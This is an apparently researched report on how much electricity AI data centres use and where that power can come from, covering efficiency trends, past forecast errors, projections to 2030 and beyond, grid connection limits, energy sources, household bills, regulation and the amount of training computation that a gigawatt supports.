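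Amazon expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta is relying on lower costs. It says that Muse, its AI agent, is expensive to run but will be profitable once revenue has grown and Muse is more than ten times as efficient. Meta expects that efficiency gain within a year.

Investors are less confident. Alphabet lost almost $500 billion in market value after its October results, which showed the slowest growth in advertising revenue for five quarters. Advertising and online shopping have paid for much of the data centre construction so far, and both are slowing at Amazon too.

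The companies plan to spend more anyway. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending could reach a trillion dollars. In an August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the leading AI companies' computing growth. But investors may finance data centres that later lose money.

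The revenue a data centre needs depends on how long its chips remain worth running. Dubach argues that the cost of running AI models is falling so fast that existing GPUs may lose their value before companies have finished writing them off. If hardware lasts only three years, the 14 GW would have to earn about $190 billion a year instead of $120 billion.

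## If chips keep getting more efficient, why does electricity use rise?

Electricity use rises because computing is growing faster than the efficiency of the machines that do it. Each year, the performance per watt of the largest AI machines has grown by about a third, while their total speed has more than doubled. In the 2010s, by contrast, the world's data centres increased their work several times over while using almost the same amount of electricity.

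### Where the efficiency came from

**Smaller transistors** provided most of the efficiency gain for half a century. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt) and to the square of the voltage. Until about 2005, engineers could lower the voltage as they shrank the transistor. A 30% shrink cut both capacitance and voltage by 30%, so the energy per switch fell by about two-thirds (0.7 × 0.7² = 0.34). Voltages have fallen little since then, because transistors leak too much current at lower voltages, so the same shrink now saves only about 30% of the energy.

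Jonathan Koomey, an American energy researcher, and colleagues calculated in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, an eightyfold improvement per decade. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000, which is a thirteenfold improvement per decade.

**Specialised chips** have made up for part of the slowdown. In 2014 Mark Horowitz, a chip designer at Stanford University, estimated that an ordinary processor used about 70 picojoules to handle each instruction, while a 32-bit multiplication took less than 4. A GPU or TPU spreads the handling energy over hundreds or thousands of multiplications.

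**Shorter numbers** save energy because the size of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. By Horowitz's figures, multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes about a fifteenth as much energy as multiplying two 32-bit ones.

**Fuller use of servers** helped because an idle server still draws a lot of power. Google's Luiz Barroso and Urs Hölzle reported in 2007 that servers mostly ran at 10–50% of their maximum load, and that even an efficient one drew about half its full power when almost idle. Suppose ten servers each draw 100 W when idle and 200 W at full load. At 10% load they draw 1,100 W in total. Two servers at 50% load can do the same work with 300 W. Virtualisation, software that lets one server act as several separate computers, made it practical to combine work on fewer servers.

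**Lower overhead** came from better cooling and power equipment. A 2007 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) study treated a PUE of 2.0 as typical, and Google's sites now average 1.09. Going from 2.0 to 1.09 cuts the electricity needed for the same computing by 45%. Going from 1.09 to the minimum of 1.0 would save only another 8%.

### How fast the largest AI machines are growing

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. Power here means facility power.

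| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit) | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |
| Power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Speed per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |

Since performance per watt is speed divided by power, the growth in power should be:

2.5 ÷ 1.34 = 1.87 times a year

This is slightly less than the 2.0 in the table. The three rates would agree exactly if they came from straight-line fits to the logarithms of the same data. But Pilz and colleagues fitted each trend separately and lack some data for many machines, so each fit may use a slightly different set of machines. Rounding also contributes. They give the doubling time for power as 13 months, or growth of 1.9 times a year, which agrees closely with the other two rates.

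Most of the growth in power comes from using more chips, but each chip also draws more. If speed per chip grows 1.6 times a year and performance per watt grows 1.34 times, power per chip grows by about 19% a year. The power draw of Nvidia's main AI chip rose at almost the same rate, from 300 W in 2017 (the V100) to 700 W in 2022 (the H100). A newer chip can therefore be more efficient and still need more power and cooling.

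Performance per watt would have had to grow by a factor of 2.5 a year to keep power constant. Even if it had grown as fast as it did in the twentieth century, by a factor of about 1.56 a year, power would still have grown by a factor of 1.6 a year.

The 1.34 figure excludes efficiency gains from lower-precision arithmetic because it compares all machines at 16-bit precision. AI training moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit numbers during the period, so useful work per watt grew faster than the table shows. Developers used the gain to train larger models, and the machines' power use kept doubling about every year.

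### The failed alarm of 1999

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect that half the grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. Bank analysts and politicians repeated the claims, especially during California's electricity shortages of 2000 and 2001.

Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate item by item and found it was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical PC with its accessories drew 1,000 W, when most drew well under 200 W. A fuller count by the laboratory found that all office computers and network equipment accounted for about 2% of US electricity use in 1999, or 3% including telephone equipment and electronics manufacturing.

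But data centres were growing quickly. Koomey estimated that their electricity use worldwide more than doubled from 71 TWh in 2000 to 153 TWh in 2005. It grew by only about 56% in the next five years, to 203–272 TWh, because the financial crisis and virtualisation reduced the number of new servers. In the United States, data centres used 67 to 86 TWh in 2010, about 2% of the country's electricity. The EPA's 2007 study had projected more than 100 TWh for 2011 if trends continued.

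### Why electricity use stayed flat in the 2010s

In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in the journal Science that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. Over those years, the number of "compute instances" (separate workloads or virtual machines) grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level, so electricity use per instance fell by about 20% a year.

Much of the saving came from moving work out of companies' own server rooms. In 2010, 79% of the computing took place in small, traditional data centres. By 2018, 89% took place in larger cloud data centres, which ran their servers at higher loads and cooled them more efficiently. A company can make this move only once, so most of the saving had already been made by 2018.

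These findings are also estimates. Masanet and colleagues calculated electricity use from counts of equipment and assumptions about how much power each type draws, as most such studies do. They also counted instances rather than operations, and one instance can involve much more computing than another. But such errors are unlikely to explain a gap between 6% and 550%.

During the flat period, some forecasters wrongly expected electricity use to stay level. In 2016 Berkeley Lab projected that US data centres would use 73 TWh in 2020, hardly more than in 2014. By its later estimates, they had already reached 76 TWh in 2018. In 2023 they used 176 TWh, which was 4.4% of US electricity and three times Berkeley Lab's current estimate of 58 TWh for 2014. Estimates of past use are also uncertain. Berkeley Lab's 2016 report put the 2014 figure at 70 TWh, about a fifth higher than its current estimate.

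AI caused only part of the rise. Berkeley Lab estimates that AI servers in the United States used less than 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Total data-centre use there grew by 100 TWh between 2018 and 2023, so AI servers accounted for about two-fifths of the increase, not counting the electricity used to cool them. The number of ordinary servers had also started to grow again, and operators had fewer easy ways left to offset that growth by saving electricity.

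### How much electricity data centres use now

The table combines estimates from different researchers, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Year | World data centre electricity (TWh) | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 71 | Koomey |
| 2005 | 153 | Koomey |
| 2010 | 203–272 | Koomey |
| 2010 | 194 | Masanet and colleagues |
| 2018 | 205 | Masanet and colleagues |
| 2024 | 415 | IEA |
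| 2025 | 485 | IEA |
| 2030 | 950 (projection) | IEA |

The two sets of recent figures are reasonably consistent. The IEA says that use grew by 12% a year in the five years to 2024, which implies about 235 TWh in 2019, a plausible increase from 205 TWh in 2018.

AI now causes most of the growth. The IEA estimates that electricity use at AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh, or about half of the total for all data centres. These figures imply that AI data centres used roughly 100 TWh in 2024 and 150 TWh in 2025, so they accounted for about 50 of the 70 TWh that data centres added in 2025. Use at other data centres grew by about 6%.

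Two countries dominate the IEA's regional projections from April 2025, shown in the table. The 2024 levels are calculated from the increases the IEA gives.

| Region | 2024 (TWh) | Increase by 2030 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 185 | 240 | 425 |
| China | 105 | 175 | 280 |
| Europe | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Japan | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Data centres used about 540 kWh per person in the United States in 2024 and less than 1 kWh per person in Africa.

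National averages hide large local differences. In Oregon, data centres went from about 3% to about 23% of the state's electricity use in a decade and caused 96% of the growth in power sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026), by EPRI, a research institute of the US power industry, projects that new capacity will spread to states that have little now. In its medium scenario, data centres exceed 20% of electricity use in seven more states by 2030, including Oregon.

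All computing used about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to Koomey (2026) in *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*. Data centres used 1.5%, about a quarter of that total.

### Projections for 2030 and beyond

Recent projections of data centre electricity use in the United States are much higher than older ones. Berkeley Lab's latest study, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), projects that data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. The share is now about 4.5% (Marshall, 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). Reaching 649 TWh would require growth of about 20% a year from 2023, slightly faster than the 18% a year between 2018 and 2023.

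EPRI gives a wider range of 380 to 790 TWh for 2030, which is 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios.

The Berkeley Lab figure of 649 TWh is hard to reconcile with the IEA's figures. It is about 50% higher than the IEA's 2025 projection for the United States and equals two-thirds of the 950 TWh that the IEA still expects for the whole world. Replacing the IEA's American figure with Berkeley Lab's, and leaving other countries unchanged, would raise the world total to about 1,170 TWh.

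The difference is surprising because the methods are related. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) explains that Berkeley Lab starts from equipment shipments and assumes how heavily operators use the equipment, and that the IEA extended this approach to the whole world. EPRI starts from data centres that companies are building or have announced, and assumes how many they will finish. Shipment data are a good guide to the next few years, but the results depend on the assumed level of use and on how many chips go to each country. The IEA also allows for shortages of memory chips and electrical equipment, which it thinks make very fast growth before 2030 less likely.

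The IEA's April 2025 scenarios diverge widely after 2030:

- **Lift-Off:** AI spreads faster and suppliers keep up. Data centres use more than 1,700 TWh in 2035, or 4.4% of the world's electricity.
- **High Efficiency:** people use as much AI as in the central scenario, but better software, chips and buildings save more than 15% of the electricity. Use reaches about 970 TWh.
- **Headwinds:** AI spreads more slowly and local shortages delay construction. Efficiency then offsets most of the growth in computing, as it did in the early 2010s, and use levels off at around 700 TWh.

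The IEA's 2026 update keeps the central projection for 2030 almost unchanged but sees a chance of even higher use after that.

### Does efficiency itself increase demand?

The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. Economists call this a rebound effect. If a new chip halves the price of each computation and the electricity it uses, total electricity use rises only if customers buy more than twice as much computing.

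AI seems to fit this pattern. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by at least a factor of ten each year. Yet electricity use at AI data centres rose by half in 2025. If every conventional internet search were a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year in total, under 1% of data centre electricity.

Over roughly the same period, the main AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. If the number of users across the industry also tripled, electricity use per user fell by half. If people had kept doing the same tasks, it would have fallen by at least 90%, so the average user must have required about five times as much computing work. This calculation is rough because AI data centres also train models. But it is consistent with the IEA's observation that people are turning to video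 generation, step-by-step reasoning and AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation.

This doesn't prove that lower costs caused the growth, because AI models also became much more capable, and people would probably have used them more even at the old prices. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if efficiency had not improved, which nobody has observed.

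The savings from using less electricity per computation can explain only a small part of the growth in electricity use. Electricity is about 7% of the yearly cost of an AI data centre, so doubling performance per watt, with nothing else changed, would make computing only about 3.5% cheaper. A price cut that small would hardly lead customers to double their use. Falling hardware costs per operation and better software have lowered the price of computing far more, so the rebound argument is much stronger if it includes them.

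Efficiency can also increase computing where power is scarce. An operator with a 100 MW grid connection can earn more by using all of it than by leaving part unused. If new chips do twice as much work per watt, the operator gets twice the computing and the site still draws 100 MW.

For the same reason, the saving in the IEA's High Efficiency scenario is probably too large, because it holds demand for AI fixed, although cheaper AI would attract more use. But the flat years show that a rebound doesn't always outweigh the savings. Between 2010 and 2018, electricity per instance fell by more than 80%, and total use grew by only 6%.

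### What past forecasts got wrong

Huber and Mills put the internet's share of US electricity at 8%, when it was about 1%. Starting from 1%, reaching half within a decade would have required growth of nearly 50% a year. Checking how much power an ordinary PC drew would have exposed much of the error.

Berkeley Lab's 2016 projection was based on a careful count, but it assumed that energy savings would keep pace with demand. Some of those savings were nearly exhausted, and AI then added a kind of computing that barely appeared in the earlier data.

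Some forecasters made the opposite mistake during the flat years. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler projected that data centres would use between about 1,100 and 7,900 TWh worldwide in 2030, and expected about 3,000. Even their lowest figure is above the IEA's current projection, which accounts for an AI boom they didn't foresee.

The trend in total electricity use over the past ten years is therefore weak evidence about the next ten. It is more informative to forecast the number of machines, the power of each, their average load and the overhead separately, and to ask how far each can still change. This works best over two or three years, because most of the chips and buildings for that period are already on order. The IEA's projection for 2025, for instance, was accurate, but it has been tested over only one year.

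Long-range forecasts remain very unstable. In April 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF expected US data centres to need about 78 GW in 2035. It raised the figure to 106 GW in December and to 194 GW, or 20% of US power, in July 2026 (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). The US forecast grew by a factor of 2.5 in 15 months, about the same as the ratio between the IEA's highest and lowest scenarios for the world in 2035.

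## Where can gigawatts of electricity come from, and what limits them?

The United States and China generate enough electricity for many more AI data centres than they have today. The hard part is getting a gigawatt to one site within the two or three years it takes to build the data centre. Companies usually want a grid connection, but many can't get one in time, so they start with their own power plants, most of which burn natural gas.

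### AI demand and national supply

In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the UK. The American share is closer to 6% using the 500 GW that Epoch AI gives for the country elsewhere in the same article. These percentages are for sites running at full capacity. At 60–80% of capacity, the sites would draw 18–24 GW, or 4–5% of American generation.

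The estimate may prove too low. The sites in Epoch AI's database have 15.7 GW of IT power and about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, which suggests a world total of about 34 GW. If 60% of that is in the United States, the country already has about 20 GW, a year ahead of the estimate. Both percentages are very uncertain, so this is only a rough check.

American AI data centres could need 100 GW by the end of the decade if the trend continues, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). All of American industry averaged 120 GW in 2025. Growing from 20 to 100 GW in four years, at an average load of 70%, would add about 56 GW to average demand. National generation would have to grow by about 2.7% a year for AI alone, after decades of almost no growth.

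The load is also geographically concentrated. Data centres used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023, and EPRI projects that they will use 41–59% by 2030, according to Quartz (2026).

### Why a grid connection takes years

A large data centre takes 18 to 36 months to build, but new transmission lines take five to ten years, according to Quartz. A connection normally goes through these stages:

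1. The developer asks the utility for a certain amount of power at a certain place and date. Developers often apply in several places for one project, so the utility can't tell how many requests are serious.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at its busiest hour with the new load, then repeat the simulation with each important line or transformer out of service. Where something would overload, they work out what to upgrade. If a project ahead in the queue drops out, they may have to start again.
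3. The developer and the utility agree on the upgrades and on who pays for them.
4. The utility orders the equipment. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, and the transformers that connect new power plants take 144. The research firm Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American supply of power transformers was 30% short of demand in 2025.
5. If the existing lines can't carry the load, the utility builds new ones, which need a route, permits and land. American companies built 1,700 miles of high-voltage line a year from 2010 to 2014, but only 180 miles in a recent two-year period.

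A year of studies and a 128-week wait for a transformer add up to about three and a half years, even without a new line. A site next to a substation with spare capacity can connect much sooner.

A former utility executive told Barringer that the Salt River Project, a Phoenix utility, had 42 data centre projects in its queue, totalling more than 10,255 MW. The most power the utility had ever delivered to all its customers was 8,219 MW, on a day in August 2024 when the temperature reached 47 °C. Developers will not build all 42 projects, but the utility has to plan new lines and power plants before it knows which ones they will build.

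New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid in a region from Illinois to North Carolina, proposed in November 2026 to study large loads and new generators together in a one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. This would shorten the second stage but not the wait for transformers and lines.

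### Building power plants for data centres

The table compares the main sources of power. The costs are rough estimates, explained below.

| Source | Example | Time to get power | Capital cost ($ billion per GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Phoenix | 3–4 years with new transformers, 5–10 with new lines | Depends on the upgrades |
| On-site gas | Colossus, Memphis | 4 months if turbines are available, up to 7 years if not | 1.7 |
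| Solar and batteries | Mesa, Arizona | 1–2 years after permits | 7.5 |
| Restarted reactor | Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania | About 4 years (planned) | 1.9 |
| New reactors | Vogtle, Georgia | About 10 years | Over 13 |

Gas turbines are the quickest option for a company that can get them. Ostrovsky notes that they helped xAI open the first Colossus, a 140 MW site, in four months. Abilene's developers also planned to start with on-site gas and connect to the grid later. But demand for turbines is so high that some buyers face a seven-year wait, and some data centres use refurbished jet engines instead.

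In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of gas turbines adds $168 million to the cost of a 100 MW site, which implies that the turbines originally cost $168 million. If the yearly payments are 13% of the purchase price, the rate Epoch AI uses for facilities, the turbines cost about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour at 70% load. Fuel adds about 4 cents, assuming a small turbine that burns 10 million BTU per megawatt-hour and gas at $4 per million BTU. The total of about 7.6 cents is close to the 8.34 cents Epoch AI assumes for electricity, though maintenance and spare turbines would raise it.

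Solar power is cheap during the day, but data centres also need electricity at night. The Salt River Project, Meta and the Danish energy company Ørsted have worked on a 300 MW solar field with a battery of similar power near Meta's site in Mesa. A desert solar farm averages about 30% of its capacity, so this one would supply roughly 90 MW on average. A steady gigawatt would need about 3.3 GW of panels, plus about 14 GWh of batteries for the 14 hours a day with little sun. Even with that much equipment, the site would run short in cloudy weeks and in winter. The table is based on assumed costs of $1.2 billion per gigawatt of panels and $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage.

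Some solar projects linked to data centres don't supply them with electricity. For example, Microsoft plans a 250 MW solar project to offset the gas power that its Wisconsin site uses.

Restarting a closed reactor costs much less than building a new one. In September 2024 Constellation Energy agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the output to Microsoft. Constellation expected to spend $1.6 billion and finish in 2028. Few closed American reactors are in good enough condition to restart. The Three Mile Island reactor will also feed the regional grid, so data centres will still need their own grid connections.

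The two newest reactors at Vogtle have a combined capacity of about 2.2 GW. They cost more than $30 billion and entered service in 2023 and 2024, after about a decade of construction. At that price, new nuclear power would add about a third to the $38 billion cost of a 1 GW data centre.

### Will power stop the growth of AI computing?

Those who expect power to stop the growth cite long queues, shortages of turbines and transformers, rising prices and local opposition. Others think AI companies can pay to get around most of these obstacles. Ostrovsky argues that companies willing to buy the chips will probably find the money for the power, since energy costs far less than hardware. In Epoch AI's cost model, electricity is 7% of the yearly cost, so tripling its price would raise the total by about 14%.

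American power generation has hardly grown in decades, but neither has demand. Electricity prices offer some evidence that weak demand, rather than an inability to build power plants, explains the slow growth. Average prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s after adjusting for inflation, whereas a long-running shortage would have pushed them up.

However, if turbine factories are already full, an AI company that pays extra gets its turbine sooner and another buyer waits longer. Paying more can therefore get AI companies power ahead of other customers, but it doesn't guarantee enough for all their plans. Supply depends on how quickly manufacturers expand, and they may hesitate to build factories for a boom that could end. Money also does less to overcome a town's opposition to a data centre.

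Power shortages have not stopped growth so far, although the largest sites have reached a gigawatt later than Epoch AI forecast. The owners of these sites arranged their power before the latest rush for turbines, so the sites are weak evidence about power supply in 2029. Until about 2028, shortages seem more likely to delay projects and move them to places with plenty of gas than to stop overall growth. Reaching 100 GW by 2030 is much less certain.

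### Using less power at peak hours

Utilities build a grid for its busiest hours, so most of the time it has capacity to spare. A data centre that cuts its load during the busiest hours can use that spare capacity for the rest of the year. If data centres reduced their yearly energy use by 0.25% in this way, the American grid would have room for another 76 GW of demand, according to Ostrovsky. A 0.25% reduction is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year, or running at three-quarters load for 88 hours.

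Going without power occasionally would cost a data centre much less than opening late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100 MW site where the computing lost during 22 hours without power would cost about $6 million a year, while opening three months late would cost $178 million.

However, there are practical obstacles. A training run can save its progress and pause, but customers expect AI services to answer at any hour. The 76 GW is also a national total, and spare capacity elsewhere doesn't help a site whose local power line is already full. A heatwave may also last longer than the site's owner expected.

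Batteries or backup generators could keep the computers running while the site draws less from the grid. Diesel generators are a poor choice because American sites that emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year face much stricter permit rules. Epoch AI says that gigawatt-scale generators might reach this limit in a few hours. Large new standby engines are allowed to emit up to 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, a gigawatt of them would emit 100 tons in about 14 hours, still less than the 22 hours needed.

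PJM tried to make flexibility compulsory for some customers by proposing to cut power to large loads that had not arranged matching new generation. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission, rejected most of the plan in October 2026. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

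### Splitting a training run between sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place could train a model at several sites at once. If trends continue, the largest training runs could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW. A site can draw on several plants through the grid, but few places have transmission lines that could deliver that much power.

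In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and works on different training data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They average the changes before starting the next step. For two sites, the bandwidth needed in each direction is:

bandwidth = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ time allowed

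For a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, exchanged in five seconds:

10¹² × 16 ÷ 5 = 3.2 × 10¹² bits per second

One modern long-distance fibre can carry several times this much, and the signal delay is tiny compared with a step lasting several seconds. The links inside each site must be far faster, because the chips there share the work of running a single copy of the model.

In 2023, Google trained Gemini Ultra, a leading model, on chips in several data centres, but it didn't say how far apart they were.

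Sites can also exchange results less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers tested a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of chips work independently for hundreds of steps between exchanges. With eight groups, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. That would reduce the 3.2 terabits per second in the example to an average of 6.4 gigabits per second. But the models in the test had at most 400 million parameters. The company Prime Intellect used a similar method in 2024 to train a 10-billion-parameter model across three continents, with up to 112 H100s. Colossus 2 has more than 10,000 times that computing capacity, so these tests don't show how well the method works for the largest models.

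Splitting a run across sites also creates more points of failure, and a fault at one site can hold up the others. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected single-site training to remain normal for two years. It estimated that the largest run in late 2027 would need about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, half of what it expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have. Fairwater's expected completion has since slipped to 2028, and the largest site today has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A run of the estimated size in late 2027 might therefore need more than one site.

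### Household bills

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. A utility with spare capacity can spread the fixed cost of its lines and power plants over more sales, so rates may fall. If the utility has to build more lines or plants, rates rise unless the data centre pays for them.

State figures suggest that the first effect was often stronger until recently. Ostrovsky cites a 2025 Berkeley Lab study that found lower average retail prices where electricity use had grown. In Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, where data centres use an unusually large share of the power, prices often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. These patterns don't prove that data centres lowered household bills, because companies prefer states with cheap power, and the average price across all customers falls when large users on low rates buy more, even if household rates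 stay the same.

Wholesale electricity in the PJM region cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres, equivalent to a rise of up to 19% from the year-earlier price.

PJM also has a capacity market, which pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. The price depends on demand forecasts, so planned data centres can raise it before they are built. Data centres added an estimated $9.3 billion to the cost for 2025–26, according to Quartz, and the average household bill was expected to rise by $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. Some observers attribute the increase to PJM's forecasts rather than actual demand. Electricity prices in Texas, which also has many new data centres but relies less on forecasts, rose only about as fast as the national average.

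Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimate that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could raise the average American electricity bill by 8% by 2030. In central and northern Virginia the increase could exceed 25%.

### Air, climate and water

The clearest evidence of harm to local air comes from Memphis, where xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power the first Colossus. University of Tennessee researchers found in 2025 that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung diseases, spiked in nearby neighbourhoods after the turbines arrived. Sites that take all their power from the grid don't pollute their neighbours' air in this way, although distant power plants may burn more fuel to supply them.

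Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. According to Ostrovsky, the non-renewable share of their electricity rose from about 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, compared with 57% for the American grid. The grid figure is close to the share of fossil fuels alone, so "non-renewable" probably excludes nuclear power here.

American data centres directly used about 17.4 billion gallons of water in 2023, while agriculture used about 2,000 times as much. The local effect varies widely. Meta calculated that its site in Goodyear, Arizona, used about 56 million gallons of drinking water a year, as much as 670 local households. Google used nearly eight times that amount at The Dalles in 2024.

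Some published figures for data centres' water use can't be right. Barringer repeats a magazine's estimate that nearly 60 data centres in Phoenix need 177 million gallons a day. That is about 65 billion gallons a year, almost four times the national total for data centres in 2023. The estimate may include water used at power plants, or it may be a mistake.

### New rules and moratoria

In October 2025 the US Department of Energy instructed FERC to write rules for connecting large loads quickly and fairly, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules or change them, rather than setting one national rule. The orders cover faster studies, protection of other customers from extra costs, on-site power plants and new kinds of service for flexible loads. Sorg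 and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that the Trump administration had wanted more.

Congress then passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. It makes data centres pay all the transmission costs that regulators assign to them. Utilities must obtain financial guarantees before they build anything for a data centre, and the owner may still have to pay if it later stops buying power. Utilities can't pass these costs on to households, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs* (2026). FERC has 90 days to propose the detailed rules, so it is not yet clear how regulators will decide which costs a data centre has caused.

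The act also speeds up permits for power lines and other energy projects. Several clean energy groups support it, while opponents say it weakens environmental and tribal protections, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026).

States have made their own rules about costs. In November 2025 Virginia approved a rate class under which large customers must pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for. A data centre that reserves 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for 85 MW. This protects other customers if a project turns out smaller than planned, and discourages developers from reserving power they may not need.

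In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new large data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state permits for up to a year for those that need more than 50 MW. Large projects totalling over 12 GW, including data centres, were seeking grid connections in the state, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). The pause may have little effect on the largest AI sites, because few companies had chosen New York for them. Maine's governor vetoed a similar bill because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill, according to *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

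Most restrictions are local. More than 300 local moratoria were in force across 45 states in early November 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). A University of Virginia laboratory counted 73 moratoria adopted in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, but only 28 in September. By mid-November, voters had decided 47 ballot measures on data centres that year and sided with limiting development on 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

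Fewer than 1% of the roughly 39,000 counties, cities and towns in the United States have a moratorium on new data centres. Most of these moratoria are temporary, typically lasting a year, and some may be in places where nobody planned to build. But developers need land near high-capacity power lines or gas pipelines, so the national percentage understates the effect of a ban in one of those places. The new federal act doesn't override local decisions, because most data centres don't need a federal permit.

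## How much AI training can a given amount of power support?

A site with 1 GW of IT power could carry out a training run of about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if all its chips worked on that run. The largest run that outsiders have estimated took about a ninth as much computation. But companies rarely use a whole site for one run, because they also need chips for experiments and for answering users.

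### From power to computation

The computation in a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run:

training computation = (IT power ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip × utilisation × duration

The power per chip includes the chip's share of the server, network and storage. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI buildings at The Dalles have 154 MW of IT power and 202,000 H100-equivalents, or about 760 W for each H100-equivalent. For a 1 GW site with the same ratio, the calculation is:

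1. **Chips:** 1 GW ÷ 760 W = 1.3 million H100-equivalents
2. **Peak speed:** 1.3 million × 10¹⁵ = 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic
3. **Speed at 40% utilisation:** 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s
4. **Computation in 100 days (8.64 million seconds):** 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP

H100-equivalents measure 8-bit speed, so this 16-bit result holds only for chips that, like the H100, are half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic.

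The formula gives a sensible answer for a real training run. According to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a joint study with Epoch AI, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, perhaps for about 120 days. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 4.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to EPRI's estimate of roughly 4 × 10²⁶. This checks only the arithmetic, because outsiders estimate training computation from much the same quantities.

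### Which assumptions matter most

Each quantity in the formula multiplies or divides the others, so a 10% error in any of them changes the result by about 10%. Some quantities are much more uncertain than others. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Training computation (10²⁷ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| 450 W per H100-equivalent (Meta's Hyperion, planned for 2028) | 7.7 |
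| 1,270 W (Amazon's New Carlisle) | 2.7 |
| 1,420 W (H100 chips) | 2.4 |
| 8-bit arithmetic, same utilisation | 9.1 |
| Utilisation 30% | 3.4 |
| Utilisation 15% | 1.7 |
| Utilisation 10% | 1.1 |
| Duration 180 days | 8.2 |
| Duration 8.6 months | 11.9 |
| 1 GW is facility power, with a PUE of 1.2 | 3.8 |

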